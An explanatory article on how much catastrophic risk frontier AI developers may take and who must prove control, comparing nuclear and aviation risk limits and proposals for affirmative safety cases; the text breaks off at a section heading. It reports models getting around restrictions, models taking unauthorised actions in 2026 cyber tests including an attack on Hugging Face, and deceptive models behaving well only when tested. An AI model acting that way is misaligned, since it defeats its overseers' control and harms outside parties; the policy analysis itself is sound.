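# Acceptable risk and the burden of proof for control in frontier AI development

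## Risk limits, burdens of proof and why AI raises the question

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm people will tolerate from an activity in return for its benefits. Regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power have used the idea for decades. In frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them), the idea concerns catastrophic risk, which is the chance of very large harm, from mass casualties up to human extinction. The two main questions are how large a chance of such harm, if any, developers may take, and who has to prove what before they take it.

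Both questions reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI's staff of not having grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

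Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, gave no number but wrote, in a personal capacity, that the more senior employees at AI companies are, the more they worry.

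Some critics took these statements for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Coxon, at least, had little to gain, because he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there. But their statements were hardly good advertising, and members of Congress from both parties responded by calling for new rules, as BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported.

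### What the published estimates cover

People in the field call a figure like Hubinger's a "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A figure therefore means little without a stated outcome and time span, and many of the best-known figures lack one or the other.

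Hubinger's has both, and Geoffrey Hinton's nearly does. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He had earlier said 10–20%, and had also told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has put the chance that AI destroys the world as high as 20%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from less than 0.01%, given by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, to 99.9%, given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. How far anyone should trust such numbers is also disputed.

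The heads of the large developers have been vaguer:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 17 September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going really well. The question, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), was about AI destroying humanity, but his answer did not define "badly", and the two figures leave no room for anything in between.
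- Sundar Pichai of Google gave no figure in June 2025. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and argued that the higher it rose, the more likely humanity would be to rally against it.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI told a reporter on 30 July 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low", and declined to offer even a range, as TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) recounted.

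Six weeks later, according to a paraphrase in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), Altman said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. Read literally, that sets the risk limit at zero, so a developer who thinks the risk is very low but not zero would have to stop building.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its foundation's board in September 2026, gave the most alarming recent figure. In November he put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that, within a single year, misaligned AI would stop people from living normally because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). That outcome is much broader than extinction. His other figure, "something like a coin flip" for an AI takeover, applied only if developers built as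 fast and as carelessly as they could.

Surveys use more exactly worded questions, and their results show how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues; 15% of those contacted took part. Each respondent saw at most one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. With "within the next 100 years" added, the median was still 5% and the mean was 14.4%. When the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. Taken strictly, these higher figures are inconsistent with the others, because a catastrophe through loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe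 and cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe overall. Still, for every wording, at least two in five respondents gave a chance of 10% or more.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked a panel between May and June 2026 for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert put this chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1% and 10%. An expert's overall estimate of the risk therefore depends partly on how fast they expect AI to progress, and not only on how safe they think it is.

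The highest survey figure comes from the most worried group. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people attending a summit on threats to humanity's survival, which people who think those threats are small seldom attend. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not name AI as the cause. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%.

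An exchange in the comments on that survey shows how much an estimate of "doom" depends on whether the word means AI takeover or human extinction. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, who guessed that a takeover would lead to literal extinction within three centuries about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

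### Risk, and two kinds of threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined risk for the 166 experts it surveyed as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Judging a risk requires both. A 10% chance of failure would be excellent odds for a new restaurant, but a 10% chance of killing about eight billion people amounts to an expected 800 million deaths, not counting the people who would otherwise have been born later.

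A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity, above which an activity may not go ahead. An invented example is "no more than one chance in 100,000 a year of an accident that kills a thousand people". Applying it requires an estimate of that probability. A capability threshold, which doesn't require one, is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Capability thresholds are attractive because testers can check for the ability directly, whereas reliable methods for estimating the risk are lacking, as many of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues complained.

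A capability threshold is a convenient stand-in for a risk threshold, but someone still has to argue that a model below the threshold, or above it with safeguards, keeps the probability of harm acceptably low. Usage of the term also varies. Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold to include the safeguards that would be adequate at that level, and they reserve "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

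### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inadequate. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden and must prove its case "beyond reasonable doubt". In most civil cases, the claimant bears it and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. The burden and the standard can be set separately. A rule that requires developers to prove safety, but accepts a few tests that found no danger as proof, may stop fewer models than a rule that requires the government to prove danger but lets it act on reasonable suspicion.

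The burden matters most when nobody knows. Suppose the evidence about a new model settles nothing either way:

| Who bears the burden | If the model is in fact safe | If the model is in fact dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must prove safety, so the model stops | Error: people lose its benefits | Correct: no harm |
| Objectors must prove danger, so the model goes ahead | Correct: people gain its benefits | Error: people suffer the harm |

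A regulator that doesn't know whether a model is safe may block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. No rule avoids both mistakes, so the default determines which one the regulator risks. The regulator can correct the first mistake by approving the model a year later, though a patient it would have helped cure may die in the meantime. The second can't be corrected if the model causes human extinction.

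The greater the harm a dangerous model could cause, the stronger the proof of safety has to be. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the loss from approving a dangerous model and *B* the loss from blocking a safe one. The expected loss is *pH* from approval and (1 − *p*)*B* from blocking, so approval has the lower expected loss only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is 99 times as great as the lost benefit, the model should go ahead only when the chance of danger is under 1%. If the harm is 9,999 times as great, the limit falls to 0.01%.

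The formula requires a value for *p*, however, and the people quoted above have offered values from less than 0.01% to 99.9%. That range is wide enough to produce whichever answer one prefers, so the decision still depends on the default. The default also affects how much people learn about the risk. A developer who may proceed while the matter is in doubt has little reason to pay for tests that could remove the doubt, and an objector who wins by default has as little reason to accept any test as sufficient.

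### Control, and when to ask for proof of it

Much of the argument about AI concerns controllability, which developers might have to prove. Controllability is the ability of people to direct, correct, contain and shut down an AI system, including when it would otherwise act differently. Following every instruction in testing does not prove that a model is controllable, because it does not show whether operators could stop the model if it disobeyed. Loss of control occurs when a system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it.

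Developers limit a model's access to files, code and the internet, or require a person to approve certain actions, as *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) describes. These limits make models less useful, because an assistant that can read a user's email can do more than one that cannot. The limits may also become less effective as models improve. Anthropic has written that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at "finding unexpected paths to a goal", often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

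A government or a company could demand proof of control at several points. Schuett and colleagues asked their experts about six times to check a model against thresholds: before training, during training, before deployment, after deployment, at regular intervals and whenever a new version comes out. Their list has no separate entry for use inside the company. That matters a good deal now that developers use unreleased models for their own research. Three stages recur in the debate.

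Before training, there is no model to test, but a developer can offer results from earlier models, a forecast of the new model's capabilities and a plan for containing it. According to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time, on 28 August 2026. A rule requiring proof before training would have made that date OpenAI's deadline. But some of the evidence may not exist by then. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI. If he is right, a strict rule could require evidence that only training can produce.

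Before using a finished model inside the company, the developer can test it while restricting its access. Testing can also be dangerous. During cyber tests in 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the outside world, including an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A check just before release can draw on the most evidence, since staff may have worked with the model for months by then. It can keep a dangerous model from the public, but it comes too late to prevent any harm the model could do from inside the company or by helping to build a successor.

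People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what to do, and most hold a version of one of four positions. Some want AI to meet a numerical limit on risk, as nuclear power and aviation do. Some want developers to show that they can control a powerful model before they train it. Others think AI's potential benefits can justify some chance of catastrophe. And some put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict or stop development, not on developers.

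## The view that AI should meet a numerical risk limit, as nuclear power and aviation do

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in Britain or sell an airliner in the United States has to satisfy a regulator that a deadly accident is very unlikely, and the regulators have published figures for how unlikely. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reported in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that frontier AI companies appeared to have no clear limits of this kind. Supporters of a numerical limit think AI developers should have to meet one too. Much of their case depends on how small the nuclear and aviation figures are, and therefore on exactly what those figures limit.

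### The British nuclear limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its general approach to risk in 2001. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks of death into three regions:

- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker. HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
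- **Tolerable:** between the upper and lower limits. People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million a year, for workers and public alike. HSE would not usually ask for more, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

For comparison, HSE put the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Most industries stay well inside the limits, and HSE wrote that the upper limits "rarely bite". In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in an accident in 1999–2000.

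The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the same two figures for the public in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), where they refer to one person's yearly risk of death from all possible accidents at a site. Koessler and colleagues quote them "per plant-year", but ONR's limit covers the whole site, which can hold several facilities. A single facility that only just met ONR's separate targets for accidents would expose a neighbour to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the limit for the site.

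Between the two limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. Suppose a precaution costs £1.5 million and would prevent one death on average. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but an operator under the ALARP duty would probably still have to pay for it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. ONR expects operators to accept a greater disproportion between cost and benefit where the risk is higher.

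This duty is legally binding, but most of the numerical targets are not. ONR calls the targets "approximate guidelines" and warns inspectors against being drawn into arguments over small changes to a calculation that would bring a plant just under a target. An old plant that exceeds a limit may keep running for a time if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, though ONR would consider shutting it down.

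The British framework is also under review. Many respondents to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review for the government, wanted regulators' use of ALARP re-examined. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps both figures for the risk of death but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level", because it is meant to guide where inspectors spend their time. In July, ONR (2026) said it intended to publish the final edition by the end of the year and would revise the risk framework after a government panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk had reported.

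### One in a billion per flight-hour

US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require that any "catastrophic failure condition" in an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance and not law, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. It is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of that type. For manufacturers who use numbers to show this, the guidance gives the best-known figure in aviation, an average probability "on the order of" one in a billion per flight-hour or less. The FAA may accept an estimate up to three times as high.

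Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the total chance of a crash. If a design had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, their combined probability would be about one in ten million per flight-hour. The FAA does not normally accept a number alone. It considers a purely quantitative analysis too uncertain and also wants engineering judgment and a justification of the assumptions and data.

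### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk takes no account of how many people die together. A one-in-a-million yearly risk to each of a million people could mean one death a year on average, or a million deaths once in a million years. Regulators who want to treat the second case more strictly use a societal-risk curve, also called an F–N curve. It shows the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. The simplest limit of this kind is

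*F* = *C*/*N*,

where *C* is a constant that the regulator chooses. If *C* is 0.01, accidents that kill at least 10 people may happen no more than once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 100 no more than once in 10,000 years. Ten times the deaths means a tenth of the permitted frequency. Some regulators go further. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit that divides by the square of the number of deaths, so ten times the deaths means a hundredth of the permitted frequency.

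HSE's version has only one fixed point. It proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should be intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk to people living nearby was "just tolerable". ONR is stricter about nuclear sites, where its upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year and its lower level is 1 in 10 million.

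Regulators agree less about accidents that kill many people than about individual risk. Koessler and colleagues found that the frequency regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry.

### What these limits would mean for extinction

The low end of Hubinger's estimate is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. If the chance *p* is the same every year, the chance of avoiding extinction for ten years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *p* is about 1.05%. Since extinction kills everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it is also 1.05%, roughly 100 times the upper British limit for the public and 10,000 times the lower one.

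Even so, the limit on individual risk is lenient for AI. An AI industry that barely met it could have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. That amounts to an expected 800,000 deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction over a century.

A societal-risk curve gives a far lower limit. HSE's criterion of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths corresponds to *C* = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. For eight billion deaths, the same *C* gives *F* = 0.01/8,000,000,000, or about 1 in 800 billion a year, which is less than one extinction in fifty times the age of the universe. No regulator has adopted this result as a rule. HSE meant its criterion for major industrial installations and warned that it might not apply even to a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, suggests by its title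 that people already misuse such criteria in ordinary industry.

| Yardstick | Highest yearly chance of extinction it would allow | How far 10% over ten years exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper British limit on a person's risk | 1 in 10,000 | About 100 times |
| Lower British limit on a person's risk | 1 in a million | About 10,000 times |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, extended as 1/*N* | 1 in 800 billion | About 8 billion times |
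| ONR's upper level for 100 deaths, extended as 1/*N* | 1 in 8 trillion | About 80 billion times |
| Dutch nuclear limit, extended as 1/*N*² | 1 in 64 billion trillion | About 700 million trillion times |

Anyone who says that AI should meet "the nuclear standard" therefore has to specify which standard, because the choice of limit can matter more than the choice of risk estimate. If LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% refers to ten years, the yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000, which would be tolerable under the limit on individual risk. But a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 would be 8 million times what HSE's extended curve allows.

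The duty to reduce risk might be more demanding than the upper limit. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death prevented, a precaution that cut the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would be worth £800 billion a year. HSE took that value from road scheme appraisals and never intended it for valuing extinction risk. But if an AI developer had the same duty as the operator of a British chemical works, it could hardly argue that a safety measure was too expensive for the company. It would have to argue that the measure does not work, or that society would lose benefits of a similar size.

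### Forms an AI limit could take

A rule for AI would have to define the harm, how to express its likelihood, and where to set the cut-offs. Koessler and colleagues set out the options in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The harm could be deaths, economic damage or a dangerous event, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The likelihood could be a number, a range or a word like "low", though regulators rarely settle for words. There could be one cut-off or several, with a different response at each.

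The rule would also have to specify which routes to harm it covers, and over what period. A 12-month limit would fit a company's planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that took three years to develop. A limit that covers more routes can be higher. American rocket launches once had to meet separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total about the same.

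The number of developers raises a similar problem. If ten companies may each impose a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of extinction, everyone faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. ONR avoids this by counting all the facilities on a nuclear site together. A limit for AI would need a way to divide the permitted risk between companies.

For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, the amount a model adds. They would state this limit in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They are less sure which baseline to use. If each company is allowed to include the risk its rivals are about to create in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

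### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

In most industries, a company estimates the risk of an activity, compares it with the limit and adds safeguards until the estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for this to be the main method. They would instead use a risk threshold chiefly to help set capability thresholds, in four steps:

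1. A regulator, or failing that a company, decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Analysts map the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to the harm.
3. They estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check new models against it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit on the added risk of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1 in 100,000 a year. Analysts believe that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of success. A model that can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes would raise each group's chance to 1 in a million. Across 20 groups, the added risk is about 1 in 56,000 a year, which is over the limit, so the ability to correct laboratory mistakes becomes a capability threshold. If safeguards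 would keep nine groups out of ten from getting the help, the added risk falls to about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is below the limit, so a model with the ability may go ahead with those safeguards in place.

From then on, testers only need to check for the ability. The risk limit is still useful because without it, a company may tolerate much more risk from one ability than from another. It may also set a threshold too strictly by considering only whether an ability could lead to a disaster, and not how likely that is.

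This method still relies on an unreliable estimate. In the example, the result depends on the number of groups and their chances of success. The method does require the estimate earlier, when no finished model is waiting for release and the company has less reason to skew the figures. But once analysts have turned a weak guess into a precise-looking test of ability, people may forget how weak the guess was. The method also suits misuse better than loss of control, for which analysts have no attackers to count and much less idea of the steps that lead to harm.

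Koessler and colleagues accept that the estimates are poor, so for now they would not let a risk threshold settle any decision on its own. A company that exceeded it might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or run further tests. They would give the threshold more weight if the estimates improve. They would also prefer regulators to set it, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

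Later researchers have borrowed more directly from nuclear power and aviation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 framework by Campos and colleagues that adapts established practice in both industries. But it also describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI and warns that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management.

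### How far the comparison holds

The nuclear and aviation limits were based on long experience. ONR describes the British framework as resting on "actual industrial information", and HSE could compare its figures with yearly death rates for farming, mining and domestic gas. AI has no such record, because it has not caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries Hubinger. Koessler and colleagues add that researchers do not understand well how AI systems work or why they fail.

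That difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Engineers calculate a figure such as one accident killing 100 people in ten million years of a reactor's operation, because they can't observe a reactor for that long. They take the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, work out which combinations of failures would release radiation, and multiply the rates. If two independent safety systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. The method works because engineers know the parts and can check whether the failures are independent. An AI model that looks for ways around its restrictions would break the assumption of independence, since whatever leads it past one safeguard may also lead it past the next.

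Regulators also impose requirements for dangers they can't quantify. The FAA found that it could not determine the probability of the many situations in which passengers might have to evacuate an aeroplane, so it exempted some cabin safety equipment from the probability rule and required particular design features or reliability tests instead. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts strict checks on how engineers specified and built them. Under ONR's draft, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard, meaning what could go wrong and how badly, where knowledge of the risk is uncertain. These precedents support strict regulation of AI, through requirements on design and control at least as much as through a numerical limit.

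Another difference is who chose the limits and what they weighed. HSE produced its first document on nuclear risk in 1988 after a recommendation from Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE believed the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how they are controlled. The limits that followed reflect a judgment that electricity and employment are worth a small risk, and larger benefits would justify a looser limit. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators since then have copied figures from other industries or countries. They doubt that copying would work for AI, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry.

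It would be hard to work out how much looser the limit should be. Shipping regulators once used airlines' revenue as a measure of aviation's value to society when calculating how much benefit outweighs one death. The same calculation for AI would leave out most of the value of a scientific discovery, since little of that value becomes revenue for the AI company.

The British framework also supports people who oppose accepting any risk of human extinction. HSE wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because the consequences are too extreme. It did not say which risks it meant, but the death of everyone is an obvious candidate. But HSE also thought that what people tolerate may differ "in peace or war", and anyone who sees AI development as a contest with a hostile power could cite that to argue for a higher limit.

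How much risk to accept is a value judgment, and people can make it before they know how large the risk is. This gives supporters of a limit a good reply to the objection that nobody can yet measure the risk. HSE described its own boundaries as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation that reflect "the value preferences of stakeholders". Developers already make the same judgment, without stating it, whenever they release a model. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit fixed in advance would make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. They concede that it would also give the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

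A limit can be useful even when the estimates are rough. If a developer's own researchers believe the risk is 100 times the limit, they could be wrong by a factor of 50 and the model would still fail. The limit helps much less when some estimates are above it and others below, as they are for AI. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, which in both nuclear power and aviation is the company. The FAA expects the manufacturer to supply "convincing evidence", and ONR expects the operator to justify its case. Under the same rule, an AI developer that could not produce a credible estimate would fail, and the limit would amount to a ban until someone found a way to measure the risk. Koessler and colleagues avoid that result by letting the limit inform decisions without determining them, but a company could then exceed it and still go ahead.

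## The view that developers must show control before they train

Some people would support a rule that barred companies from training a very powerful AI model until they had convinced a regulator that people would be able to control it.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for this view in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024. They rejected the idea that powerful new systems are "safe unless proven unsafe" and wrote that developers "should carry the burden of proof" that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in testing may succeed in a slightly different setting. If regulators had to prove danger, every dangerous ability the tests missed would count in the developer's favour.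 Developers also know their systems best, and governments may not gain the expertise to catch up.

The paper also argues that stricter rules are a matter of fairness, because without them companies could end up "reaping the rewards of AI development while leaving society to deal with the consequences". Those consequences might include an irreversible loss of control.

Holders of this view don't want to rely on lawsuits because the harm they fear would be irreversible. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, debated the question in late 2025 with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. According to the transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball pointed out that a company whose model causes harm is already liable for damages. Tegmark asked, "Who do they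 pay if we're all extinct?" and Ball agreed that liability doesn't help in that case. Tegmark thought that learning from mistakes had worked well for fire and cars, where safety rules followed the deaths, but would fail for any technology as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb, because even one mistake would be too many.

### Why a check at release may come too late

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. That is a good argument for a check before internal use, but holders of this view want one before training begins.

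One reason is that developers can't predict exactly what a training run will produce. Bengio and colleagues noted that new abilities appear without anyone programming them, and that people often discover them only after deployment. A model could therefore become dangerous partway through training, before anyone has tested it. Another reason is that once a model exists, someone can steal its weights, the numbers that make it work, and run it without the developer's safeguards.

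Tegmark compared AI research with experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Scientists need special laboratories and prior approval for some of that work because the experiment itself is hazardous, even if nobody sells the result.

How well the comparison holds depends on the training run. If a developer cuts a run off from the internet and secures the weights well, the model has few ways to harm anyone outside. The developer could then address much of the concern about training by proving that its containment works, which is easier than proving that the finished model will be safe to use.

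### Affirmative safety

Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) proposed that governments ban AI development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer provides "affirmative evidence of safety". The developer would have to show that its systems are safe, well understood and controllable. *Affirmative safety*, by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), turned the idea into a procedure.

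The regulator first lists the kinds of harm it wants to prevent and sets the highest probability it will accept for each. As illustrations, Wasil and colleagues suggested 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They gave no time period, which greatly affects how strict these limits are. If 1 in 100,000 is the limit for loss of control from all AI in a year, it is ten times as strict as the upper British limit on one person's risk of death. If it applies to each model, and companies train 50 such models a year, the yearly risk could reach about 1 in 2,000.

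The developer then has to show the regulator that its activities stay below every limit. It does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Wasil and colleagues described three kinds of technical evidence for safety cases.

Behavioural evidence comes from what the model does. Testers try to provoke harmful outputs, and finding none is stronger evidence when their attempts are more varied and hostile. Researchers can also run a "sandwiching" experiment, in which a novice trains an AI system on a task by giving it feedback. An expert then checks whether the system has learned the task or only how to give answers that satisfy the novice. The novice stands in for future human overseers who know less than the AI they supervise.

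Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. It matters because a deceptive model might behave perfectly whenever it detects a test. Wasil and colleagues proposed giving the developer, say, 100 models that produce identical outputs on a set of inputs. Some follow instructions, while others would ignore them if they inferred that nobody was watching. To pass this test, the developer must identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone.

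Developmental evidence concerns how the developer builds the model. Ideally it would be a mathematical proof that a design or training process keeps the model within stated bounds.

The developer must also present evidence about its organisation. It needs security good enough to protect the weights, and an emergency plan that includes alerting the government and shutting the model down. It also needs a sound safety culture, which outside inspectors could assess as they do at nuclear plants, by watching procedures, interviewing staff and examining past decisions.

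Wasil and colleagues admitted that much of this evidence did not yet exist. In 2024 they knew of no finding from research on models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Their scheme is meant to apply before development as well as before deployment, but behavioural and cognitive evidence both require a trained model.

One way round this is to ask for proof in stages. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that technical teams present a safety case to their project's board before passing each predetermined threshold. Evidence from a model at one threshold would then support the decision to build the next. This works as long as each model resembles the last. If an important ability appears suddenly between two thresholds, the weaker model provides little evidence about the stronger one.

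Anthropic has accepted parts of the idea. An early version of its safety policy, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, said that complying might require affirmative evidence of a model's safety, "which is generally not possible today". In a later version, the company promised an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals once a model passed a high threshold for automating AI research. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) pointed out that the company promised to reduce the risks to "acceptable levels" without defining them. A developer that chooses its own standard after building the model has only nominally accepted the burden of proof.

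### How drug makers came to bear the burden

American drug law once put the burden of proof on the government. Under a 1906 act, officials had to show that a medicine's label was false before they could take it off the market. After 1912, they could also act against false health claims if they proved intent to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman sold for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used Banbar, but the jury found in his favor.

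In the 1930s a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a chemical relative of antifreeze, killed 107 people, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but an application was approved automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act on it in time. In 1962 Congress also required substantial evidence from "adequate and well-controlled studies" that the drug worked, and it ended automatic approval, so manufacturers had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it.

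The 1962 law followed the scandal over thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused severe birth defects. Tegmark cited the drug in his debate with Ball, but wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The FDA ties it to 17 births in the United States. The thousands of other victims were mostly in Western Europe, where the drug was on sale. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. The true story supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does, because it shows a check before sale preventing a disaster.

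Still, drug law is a better precedent for a check before use than for one before training. A company needs permission to test a drug on people and again to sell it. To get the first permission, it submits results from animal tests, so it has already made the drug. A similar AI rule would let a developer train a model, then require evidence before staff used it widely and again before release. People who want proof before training are asking for more than drug law requires, and they have to argue that making the model is itself dangerous.

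The FDA also has an agreed method for judging the evidence, the controlled trial. Regulators have nothing comparable for deciding whether a model will obey people once it is able to resist them. Governments would still need expertise if the burden moved to developers, because somebody has to judge the developer's argument. The FDA doesn't demand certainty. It approves drugs with known side effects if the benefits are greater, and it relies on reports from doctors and companies to catch dangers that the trials missed. A regulator could not count on such reports to catch a fatal mistake about superintelligence.

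### Weak and strong precaution

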